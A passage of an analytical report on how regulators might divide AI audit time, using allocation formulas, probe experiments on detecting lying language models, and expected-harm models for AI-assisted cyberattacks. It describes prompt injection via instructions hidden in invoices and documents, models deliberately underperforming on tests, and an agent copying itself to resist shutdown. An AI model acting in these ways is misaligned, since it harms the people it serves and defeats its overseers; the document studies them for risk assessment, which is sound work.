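Here ln is the natural logarithm. A system gets no time if V × k is below λ, because even the first day spent auditing it would avert less harm than a day spent elsewhere. To find λ, the regulator tries different values in a spreadsheet until the days add up to its budget.

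Under this formula, a system that is very easy to audit needs only a few days, and spending days on one that is nearly impossible to audit achieves little. The longest audits go to systems between these extremes that could cause a lot of harm.

### Three systems and 300 days

In this invented example, a regulator has 300 auditor-days a year for three systems. System A is a very capable coding agent that can change a large software company's live systems, and its worst behaviour is rare and hard to draw out. System B makes payments for a bank, and system C answers customers' questions for a retailer. The flaws in B and C are easier to find.

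| System | V: harm that findings could avert ($ million a year) | k: rate of finding problems (per day) | V × k: harm averted by the first day, roughly ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| B | 40 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| C | 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Although A has two and a half times as much harm at stake as B, the first day of auditing is worth more on B. If the regulator has only 29 days, it should spend them all on B. If it has more, it should divide its time between A and B, adding C only once the budget passes about 148 days. Beyond that, A should get three-quarters of each additional day.

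With 300 days, the best split gives A about 216 days, B 65 and C 19. Suppose the regulator uses a grid that puts A and B in the top tier and C in the tier below, and top-tier audits last twice as long.

| Way of dividing 300 days | A | B | C | Harm averted ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 216 | 65 | 19 | 104.7 |
| In proportion to V | 200 | 80 | 20 | 104.1 |
| Grid | 120 | 120 | 60 | 92.4 |
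| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.9 |
| Everything on the largest risk | 300 | 0 | 0 | 77.7 |

The best split averts $17.8 million more than an equal split, and the grid achieves $5.5 million of that gain, or about 31%. The two systems with the most at stake, A and B, get the longest audits, so the grid doesn't misrank anything, but it loses most of the possible gain by giving both 120 days. By the end of those audits, another day on A would avert $274,000, compared with about $33,000 for B.

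Changing the length of the audits wouldn't help much, because no choice of lengths can avert more than about $94.4 million in harm as long as A and B share a tier. A regulator who ranks the systems perfectly but spends everything on the top-ranked one gets the worst result in the table.

Dividing the days in proportion to V works almost as well as the best split, but only because of how the rates happen to fall. If A had B's rate of 0.03 and B had A's rate of 0.005, the proportional split would avert $117.5 million, less than the $120.3 million from an equal split. The best split would then give B more days than A and avert $124.4 million. Even exact figures for the harm at stake therefore don't determine how long each audit should be. (The regulator may of course also have V wrong.)

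An agency can approve audit time in blocks of 20 days rather than calculate it to the exact day. If it always assigned the next block where it would avert the most harm, it would give A 220 days, B 60 and C 20. This would avert $104.6 million, almost as much as the best split.

Set-up time matters more, because auditors may have to read documents and connect their tools before they can find anything. If that took ten days for each system, the best plan covering all three would avert $99.3 million, while skipping C and dividing the time between A and B would avert $100.2 million. An agency with many small systems and long set-up times may do better to audit some of them properly and skip others.

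The regulator can also use the formula to judge the size of the budget. At the best split, λ is 0.17, so one more auditor-day would avert about $170,000 of harm. If a day of auditing costs much less than that, the regulator has a good case for hiring more auditors.

### How audits respond to access, data and compute

The rate k depends on both the system and what auditors can see. Goyal and colleagues provide experimental evidence on this, although they varied the auditors' resources, not the number of days. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks in place of human auditors.

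For each task, they varied access, data and compute, and ran every combination 64 times. Access ranged from the model's outputs alone, to the scores or word probabilities behind them, to its hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and output). Data was the number of queries or conversations available to the probe, and compute was the probe's size in parameters.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe size | What helped most |
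|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect when a language model is lying | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access, mostly to one hidden layer |

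In the fairness task, auditors estimate a gap that can range from 0 to 1. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs. Auditors can already see the outputs and mainly need enough of them to estimate the averages well.

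The manipulation task gave the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's predictions stayed at about 0.5, however much data or compute they had. On average, access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but more compute rarely helped.

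The access auditors needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the simulated developer replaced the real answer with one the model was about equally confident in. In an easier version, it used the most similar query with the opposite answer. The model tended to be unsure about that query, and auditors could then detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

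In the lie detection task, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Using the hidden layer nearest the output improved AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company that opens only that layer to auditors might therefore give them most of what they need for this task.

Data also had diminishing returns. When the largest probes could see only the text of replies, AUROC rose as follows:

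| Conversations | 100 | 180 | 300 | 560 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.698 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.863 |

Each of the first 80 extra conversations added about 50 times as much as each of the last 1,200, partly because the later conversations mostly repeated earlier statements. A more varied set might have kept helping for longer. The pattern supports diminishing returns, but no single value of k fits it. The gains fall quickly at first and then more slowly than the formula predicts, as they would if some lies were easy to detect and others hard. If gains in a real audit follow the same pattern, the formula would undervalue the later weeks of a long audit.

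Goyal and colleagues also examined how far one resource can replace another. Averaged across the four language models, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035.

These averages hide large differences between models. On Mistral, the largest probes scored 0.88 with 3,000 conversations and word probabilities, and 0.85 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, so extra data more than made up for the lack of hidden-layer access. On Qwen, the same combinations scored 0.88 and 0.98. A regulator that set an access requirement after testing one model could easily require too much or too little access to another.

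More resources can make an audit worse if the problem differs from the one auditors prepared for. With the most data and full access, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who says they intend harm. Training on more conversations slightly lowered the average score on these other lies whenever the probe had access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes became too closely fitted to the original kind. Auditors may therefore gain more by spending an extra month on a new test than on refining an existing one.

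Two of the three tasks used small artificial classifiers, and the third used a benchmark, so these figures can't supply a value of k for systems A, B or C. Better audit methods might also achieve more with the same resources. But the experiments are a good reason for a regulator to negotiate over access and data before it adds auditor-days. If better access doubled the rate for A from 0.005 to 0.01, the best split of 300 days would avert $127.5 million instead of $104.7 million. Without that access, averting as much would take about 487 days.

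A day's work also varies with what auditors examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model itself, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, require scarce specialists and go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways around their safeguards keep appearing. Ordinary IT auditors can audit the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

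V depends partly on how long a finding stays valid. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. If a finding about one model became useless when its successor arrived, it would protect people for only about that long, but a finding about who can approve a release might remain useful through several models. The regulator can apply the same marginal rule within a single audit by moving days from testing the model to checking its access controls whenever that would avert more harm.

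### When restricting access does more than auditing

When k is close to zero, extra days of auditing achieve almost nothing. In the manipulation task, for example, a probe given only predictions could do no better than guessing, however much data it had. More access might raise k, but a company may refuse to give it, or nobody may yet know how to test for the problem.

Suppose the rate for A were 0.0005, a tenth of its original value. The best split would still give A 130 days because so much harm is at stake, but those days would avert only $6.3 million. If requiring an engineer to approve A's changes to live systems cut the $100 million of harm by a tenth, it would avert $10 million without any audit. The agent would be less useful to the company, and the regulator would have to weigh that loss against the benefit.

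ExxonMobil limited its engineering system to giving advice because nobody could reliably check the system's conclusions. Restricting access can replace a very hard audit with an easier one. Auditors still have to check the restriction, but they can usually check a permission much faster than they can find out whether an agent would ever misuse it.

### Findings that change no decision

An audit prevents harm only if someone acts differently because of it. Decision analysts call the resulting benefit the value of information. They calculate it by estimating how much better, on average, the best decision made with the information would turn out than the best decision made without it.

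Suppose an agent may have a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. The regulator can prevent the harm by imposing a restriction that costs $8 million in lost business. An audit would reveal for certain whether the flaw exists.

| Chance of a flaw | Best decision without an audit | Expected cost without an audit | Expected cost with an audit | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Allow | $0.5 million | $0.08 million | $0.42 million |
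| 16% | Allow or restrict | $8 million | $1.28 million | $6.72 million |
| 95% | Restrict | $8 million | $7.6 million | $0.4 million |

The audit is worth most when the regulator is undecided. At 95%, the regulator should impose the restriction without an audit, because the audit would almost always confirm that decision. A grid, however, would probably give this agent the deepest audit of the three. If the regulator had no power to restrict the agent and the developer wouldn't fix it, the audit would be worth nothing at any probability.

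V in the allocation formula must therefore count only the harm that someone would prevent if auditors found the cause, which is often less than a system's total expected harm. Two systems with the same expected harm can deserve very different audits if one developer can fix its system in a day and the other can't fix its own at all.

The timing of an audit affects what developers can do about its findings. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that developers have to correct deployed systems quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. If an auditor finds the same flaw before release, the developer may have more options. But Vadlamani and colleagues also argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment, when users and conditions change. Auditing only before release would miss those,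 so a regulator has to weigh a wider choice of remedies against a better chance of finding the problem.

A finding may also change nothing because people disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's errors were biased against Black defendants because its false alarm rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another definition, because its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. More auditor-days would not have settled which definition should apply. A regulator can avoid some of these disputes by deciding before an audit starts which results would lead to a restriction, a fix or a delay.

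### Products that share a base model

The allocation formula adds up the harm averted by each audit as if the audits were independent. That assumption is doubtful for AI products, since nearly all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A flaw in one of those models could affect many products, and a single audit might find it for all of them.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, explains why a priority list can't handle such connections. One common way to spend a safety budget is to choose the set of measures with the greatest total benefit. Another is to rank the measures and fund them in order until the money runs out. Cox found that the two approaches conflict when the measures' uncertain benefits are correlated, as they often are in practice. He recommends judging measures together as a portfolio, much as an investor chooses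 a mix of shares.

Ranking products by the benefit of auditing each one can lead a regulator to choose the wrong audits when products share a model, because the benefits can overlap. Suppose a regulator can afford two audits. Auditing product P would prevent $10 million of harm, product Q $9 million and product R $6 million. P and Q use the same base model, and $8 million of the benefit of auditing either comes from finding the same flaws in that model, which its developer would then fix for both products. Auditing the top two, P and Q, would prevent $11 million of harm because the $8 million counts only once. Auditing P and R would prevent $16 million.

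Correlation between audits can matter even when they don't overlap. Suppose each of two audits has a 50% chance of averting $10 million in harm. If both products use the same base model and the auditors' test either works on that model or doesn't, there is a 50% chance that both audits fail. If the products use unrelated models, the chance falls to 25%. The expected benefit is $10 million either way, so a regulator who cares only about expected harm would be indifferent. A regulator who especially wants to avoid a total failure should choose the unrelated models, even at a slightly lower expected benefit. This concern is realistic because, in the lie detection results, a probe that detected one kind of lie almost perfectly could do little better than chance on another.

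It is often better to audit the base model directly. If flaws in a model put $1 million at stake in each of 100 products, every product might fall in a low cell of the grid and get a light audit, even though the flaws put up to $100 million at stake in total. After auditing the model, the regulator would still have to examine the products for problems that come from their own tools, permissions and users, but it could spend less time on each.

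### Deterrence

Audits can also prevent harm without finding anything, because a developer who expects an audit may take more care. The allocation formula omits this effect, which matters most for the systems that get little or no time. With a budget of 140 days, the best split would give C no time. If C's developer knew that, it might skip its own safety tests, and the harm at stake could grow well beyond the $10 million that justified leaving C out.

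Suppose a developer could save $500,000 by omitting a safeguard and would pay a $10 million penalty if auditors caught the omission. A developer that cares only about money would keep the safeguard if the chance of being caught were above 5%. If the regulator audits one in ten such systems at random, and an audit catches the omission 60% of the time, that chance is 6%. Two audits could then deter the developers of 20 systems, as long as none of them knew in advance which two the regulator would choose. A smaller penalty would require more audits, and deterrence doesn't address flaws that a developer doesn't know about.

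People who want to misuse AI systems also respond to how auditors divide their time. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems don't generally suit terrorism, because terrorists gather information and compare ways of attacking before choosing one. A criminal who learned that A gets 216 days of auditing and C gets 19 might look for flaws in C instead. The harm at stake in each system would then depend partly on the audit plan. A regulator worried about deliberate misuse could keep the exact allocation secret, and should recalculate it when attackers change targets.

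## Estimating expected harm instead of assigning levels

The allocation formula depends on V, the harm per year that an audit's findings could avert, and a grid can't supply that figure. Somebody has to estimate how often a system will lead to harm and how much damage it will do. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for making such estimates and its first results for cyberattacks. The results are too uncertain to use directly in an audit budget, but the method requires analysts to write down each assumption, so people who disagree with an estimate can find out why.

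### Six steps from a scenario to a dollar figure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts by choosing scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For example, a criminal gang breaks into small companies and demands a ransom. Standard lists of attackers, targets and methods would give 560 combinations, so the analysts keep a small set of realistic scenarios that mostly have precedents and include the attacks in which AI would help most.

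The next step is to build the causal chain from the attacker to the damage. It has four factors:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

AI could increase any of these. It might bring in people who previously lacked the skill, let existing gangs work faster, get more attacks past a company's defences, or help attackers extract more money from each victim. Estimating the factors separately shows which contributes most to the total.

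The analysts usually need to split the probability of success further, because an attack involves several steps, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and spreading to other machines. They arrange these steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show what it depends on. Suppose one step has a 50% chance of success and another has 40%. If the attacker needs both, and the 40% is the chance of success once the other step has succeeded, the chance of completing both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%. If the attacker can try only one, the chance of success depends on which they choose.

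The analysts then estimate a baseline, meaning the harm that would occur if attackers got no useful help from AI. Risk analysts call the increase over this baseline "uplift". The baseline figures come from incident reports, official statistics and case studies, and a specialist reviews them. To test the review, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, although it tested only one person.

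To estimate uplift, analysts need indicators, which are measurable signs of how much an AI model could help. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap to run and allow comparisons between models. The method could also use incident reports, or experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI.

No data connect a benchmark score to success in a real attack, so experts have to estimate the connection. The analysts pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts how likely a gang would be to complete a given step if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a way of combining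 expert judgements that dates from the 1950s.

Finally, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. On each run it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and works out the annual harm. Using only one expert per run keeps an optimist's answers from diluting a pessimist's. The analysts can then report an average and a range, or the chance that expected harm exceeds some limit, such as $1 billion a year.

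### What the cyberattack models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to elite state hackers who steal secrets. It uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests whether models can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a great deal in phishing.

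Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, in which a mid-level criminal gang holds a small company's data to ransom. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who accepted were each asked for about 50 estimates, with reasons, in each of two rounds. Work on this scale takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

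In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than in the baseline, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransom attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But some of the fall probably came from how they expressed uncertainty. Some baseline ranges extended far above the best guess, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

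The ransom scenario shows the uncertainty in the results best, because both humans and simulated experts worked on it. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded because the method multiplies the factors together, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The humans' average was in the top quarter of their distribution, which happens when a few very high values pull it up. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

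Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, though they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which attacks to defend against first. The best way to divide a fixed amount of auditors' time depends only on the ratios between systems, so it wouldn't change if every estimate were ten times too low. Uneven errors would change it, for example if the estimates were ten times too low for ransom attacks but about right for phishing. Because there are human estimates for only one scenario, nobody can tell whether the actual errors are closer to uniform or uneven.

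The risk models also assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities. If a developer's safeguards sometimes stopped attackers, an analyst would multiply the estimate by the probability of getting round the safeguards. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because determined attackers could get round most safeguards at the time.

### Using language models as the experts

Human panels are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested in *Scalable Delphi* whether panels of language models could replace them. (Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's cyber study.) Nobody knows the probability of a future attack, so they first used questions with known answers. They gave each panel the scores of AI agents on a hacking benchmark and asked it to predict the score of an agent they had left out.

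On three benchmarks, the two leading models' predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They missed by about five percentage points on average, whereas guessing the average score of the other agents would have missed by 12 to 20. The panels' uncertainty estimates were much worse. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A Monte Carlo simulation that used such ranges without adjustment would understate the uncertainty in the total.

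Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, including SaferAI's ransom scenario. The simulated panels agreed with the humans on most quantities and differed most on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts. In the ransom scenario, the simulated experts' written reasoning showed that one persistent gap came from an ambiguous question. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran the panel again and got consistent answers. An agency could use simulated experts to find bad questions before it pays human experts to answer them.

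The evidence for replacing human experts entirely with simulated ones is weaker. Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than predicting how many gangs will attempt a new kind of attack. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that few human experts know both AI and the relevant kind of risk, but the report cites research that found language models' estimates unreliable in some respects. It recommends putting simulated experts through the same structured process as human ones.

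*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) extends SaferAI's approach to biological weapons. Human judgement matters even more there because experts have few past attacks to learn from, whereas cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident reports. A panel on biological weapons therefore needs people who understand the weapons and the defences against them, as well as people who can interpret the AI tests.

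### Working out one agent's expected harm

SaferAI's figures describe a type of attack worldwide, whereas an auditor often has to judge one agent at one company. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, gives a formula for an agent as its operator has set it up, including its tools, permissions and safeguards:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity of the harm

This is the loss from one use of the agent, such as one payment, so an analyst multiplies it by the number of uses in a year to get the annual loss. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it always holds, but its result is only as accurate as its inputs. Srivastava hasn't tested whether people who use the formula make better decisions.

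Separating failure from harm makes it easier to see what a safeguard does. In Srivastava's invented example, a note planted in a document made a refund agent attempt a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. The company then added a check outside the model, and none of 60 forced attempts went through. The check reduced P(harm given failure) but left P(failure) unchanged, because the agent still attempted the refunds.

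Srivastava calculates harm from misuse separately, as the probability of an attempt times its probability of success times the severity. Another calculation covers harm when an agent does exactly what its operator intended.

Suppose System B, the bank's payment agent from the earlier allocation example, makes 2 million payments a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The bank's checks miss 10% of the errors, and each missed error costs $50,000 on average.

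Errors: 2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $10 million a year

Criminals also hide instructions in the invoices that B reads. Fifty gangs each make 40 attempts per year. Half of the hidden instructions get past a filter, B follows 20% of those, and the bank's checks miss 20% of the resulting payments. An attempt therefore has a 2% chance of success, and a successful fraud costs $1 million on average.

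Fraud: 50 × 40 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $40 million a year

Errors and fraud together cost $50 million a year. If the bank could prevent 80% of this once auditors had found the causes, V would be $40 million, as in the earlier example. B might also do harm by following the bank's policies correctly, for instance by delaying the wages of customers whom the policies wrongly flag as suspicious. An analyst with no evidence about such harm should record it as unknown, not zero.

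The effects of capability, affordances and safeguards show up in different parts of the calculation.

| Change to system B | Errors ($ million a year) | Fraud ($ million a year) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Capability: a better model makes half as many errors but obeys 25% of the hidden instructions that reach it | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Affordances: a higher payment limit raises the average error to $75,000 and the average fraud to $2 million, and attracts 50% more attempts | 15 | 120 | 135 |
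| Safeguards: the bank monitors payments after they leave | 4.6 | 18.4 | 23 |

The better model makes fewer mistakes, but it is also better at carrying out complicated instructions, including those from criminals, so total expected harm rises slightly. With different numbers, the total could easily fall. The higher payment limit raises expected harm far more because it increases both the size of each loss and the number of people trying to cause one.

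The last row uses another of Srivastava's formulas. Suppose the bank detects 80% of the bad payments that pass its other checks, acts in time on 75% of those, and recovers the money in 90% of those cases. It stops 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9, or 54%, of the losses, so 46% remain. If the bank never acted in time, it would stop none of these losses, even with perfect detection. The 54% figure assumes that monitoring catches large losses as often as small ones.

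Auditors can replace some of these guesses with test results, but showing that a failure is rare takes many tests. If B passes 29 independent tests without a failure, auditors can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 10%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 such tests, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The tests must also resemble the conditions in which B operates.

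### How errors in the inputs combine

The $40 million figure for fraud is the product of six uncertain numbers. Suppose the top of each number's 90% range is four times the bottom. Multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones would give a range whose top is about 4,000 times its bottom. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a narrower range because the six numbers are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for fraud runs from about $4 million to $128 million, with an average of $40 million.

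The errors may not be independent, though. For example, gangs are likely to attack B more often if their attacks succeed more often. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals have found a serious weakness, in which case they make 3,500 attempts with a 3.5% success rate. Otherwise they make 500 attempts with a 0.5% success rate. The averages are still 2,000 attempts and 2%, but the expected number of frauds is 62.5 instead of 40, and the expected loss is $62.5 million. SaferAI's models leave out this connection between success and the number of attackers, so they may underestimate harm.

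If an AI model deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers fail to draw out what it can do, every input that depends on its test results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it in their models. Better estimates of the number of gangs would then do little to improve the total.

### Harms that resist a dollar figure

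Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them, is harder to quantify than cyberattacks because it lacks their long record of incidents. It also has no baseline without AI. Caputo and colleagues add that its severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. SaferAI's researchers originally expected their method to cover loss of control, but in the discussion below their later post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, they said they were taking a very different and more qualitative approach to it.

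Another problem is that putting a price on harms to people's rights requires a moral judgement, even when an analyst can estimate how many people an agent will wrongly refuse a benefit. Caputo and colleagues regard damage to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative. Srivastava doesn't price such harms, and suggests that analysts could instead estimate the probability that a harm reaches a defined level of severity. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* similarly reports experts' probabilities for five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks. This avoids pricing harms to rights, but a regulator with one audit team still has to decide whether a 5% chance of severe discrimination matters more than $50 million of fraud.

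When the error bars on an estimate of expected harm are unacceptably large, Caputo and colleagues would sort systems into tiers by how close they come to making a harmful scenario real. The scenarios should cover misuse, failed safeguards, effects on society and unexpected interactions between systems.

One loss-of-control scenario might be an agent that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. An agent that could copy itself but couldn't resist a shutdown would belong in a lower tier. Auditors can test for each ability without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. Unlike a label such as "high capability", the scenarios also specify what to look for.

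Caputo and colleagues don't specify how large an error bar is too large. A practical test is whether the uncertainty would change the audit plan. If a system warrants the deepest available audit at both ends of its estimated range, a regulator can use the estimate even if the range is very wide.

### When a few disasters dominate the average

Expected harm is an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose that 99% of the frauds against B cost $500,000 and the other 1% cost $50.5 million. The average is still $1 million, but just over half of the expected loss comes from the large frauds. With 40 frauds a year, a given year has a 67% chance of including no large ones. An analyst who relied on such a year's records would estimate the expected annual loss at $20 million, half its true value.

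Experts can make a similar mistake, because people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme events. The experts in SaferAI's study gave ranges for average damage, which don't show how much worse than average a single attack could be. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately, because they expect that without this their method will underestimate total damage when a few attacks cause most of it.

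Srivastava's remedy is a stress scenario, in which the analyst describes a severe but plausible event and works out whether the organisation could withstand it. For B, this might be a flaw that lets criminals send thousands of payments in an hour, overwhelming the staff who are supposed to stop them. Monitoring might halve the expected loss in an ordinary year but do nothing to reduce the loss in that hour. An analyst can use a stress scenario even when nobody can estimate how likely the event is. But without a probability, the analyst can't add the scenario to the expected loss, and a regulator can't use it to work out how many auditor-days the event justifies.

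### Attackers who respond to the estimate

SaferAI's formula resembles one from terrorism research that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that this formula is a poor guide to allocating defences. Analysts can't reliably predict what attackers will do, because attackers often know things that analysts don't. The formula also ignores correlations between its three terms, which can reverse its rankings.

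An estimate can even become wrong because people react to it. If criminals attack the retailer's agent because they read a forecast that they would attack the bank's, the forecast is less accurate than a coin toss.

Brown and Cox also warn against models that seem accurate because they predict that past patterns will continue. They quote an evaluation of a conflict warning system, which found that simple models relying on past events came close to the target of 80% accuracy but missed every new outbreak of conflict. A model of AI-assisted attacks could likewise be right in most years by repeating the previous year's figures, but miss a sharp rise in attacks.

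SaferAI's researchers accept much of this criticism. They said the biggest drawback for now is probably that their models are static, so they don't properly capture attackers copying a profitable attack or defenders spending more after heavy losses. More elaborate models could include these responses, but experts would have to estimate even more numbers. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls for regular updates to threat models as attackers' methods and the balance between attack and defence change.

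The objection is most damaging to estimates of how many attempts criminals will make. Auditors can measure how often hidden instructions get past B's filter without knowing what criminals are planning, although criminals may invent instructions that the auditors didn't try. The objection doesn't apply to B's ordinary payment errors, since nobody is trying to cause them. A regulator could work out the expected harm at 500, 2,000 and 8,000 attempts a year, and choose an audit plan that does reasonably well at all three. Brown and Cox recommend similar methods, including planning for a range of possibilities and spreading resources to hedge against uncertainty.

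### Whether precise figures mislead

A regulator who reads that B has an expected fraud loss of $40 million may soon forget that the range was $4 million to $128 million. Publishing the range helps, but the range covers only the uncertainty the analysts included. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so two competent teams could easily build different models of the same agent and get ranges that don't overlap.

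In the discussion of SaferAI's post, one commenter argued that asking experts to estimate the total harm directly would be more accurate than asking them about each step. Experts answering the broad question can account for anything they think important, such as governments intervening after heavy losses or companies using AI to fix their own flaws. The commenter added that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, the model's structure, which its designers chose, only obscures their disagreement.

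SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question may leave each expert imagining a different scenario. They cited older research in which splitting a question into parts led to better estimates, but said they didn't know whether the estimates are still better once the parts are multiplied together. They hope to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to correct the detailed ones. Until then, an agency that commissions a detailed model would be wise to ask its experts for a total as well, since this adds only one question and a large gap between their total and the model's would show that the model needs more work.

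The main argument for publishing uncertain numbers is that other people can prove them wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its authors have to explain why. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute. The test is still imperfect because AI models and criminals' methods change at the same time, so analysts may not be able to tell which caused a rise in attacks.

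SaferAI's researchers also point to nuclear safety. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such events. The study was useful because it found a neglected route to disaster, even though its probabilities were disputed. A model of B could likewise show auditors that hidden instructions in invoices deserve more of their time than payment errors. The nuclear example offers less support for trusting the model's totals, since publishing an estimate of how often a reactor's valves fail doesn't change how often they fail.

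## When numerical estimates beat coarse categories, and when they do not

No published study appears to have tested whether allocating AI audit effort by grid or by numerical estimates averts more harm. Such a study would need far more outcome data than anyone has collected. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the data needed to test a simpler claim, that more automated AI systems cause harm more often. Researchers would need records of more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them involving systems with little automation, as well as the size of each loss and the number of systems in use.

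The number of systems in use is especially hard to find. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), public data on deployment and use don't exist for most types of AI harm, and incident databases compiled from news reports give only a lower bound on harm. A regulator who knows that payment agents caused 30 losses last year also needs to know how many payments they made to calculate a failure rate.

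Researchers in software security and workplace safety have compared coarse cut-offs with numerical predictions. Both fields have much better records than AI does, so their results show how well numerical estimates can work when there is plenty of data. That difference in data is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the results to AI.

### Choosing which software flaws to fix

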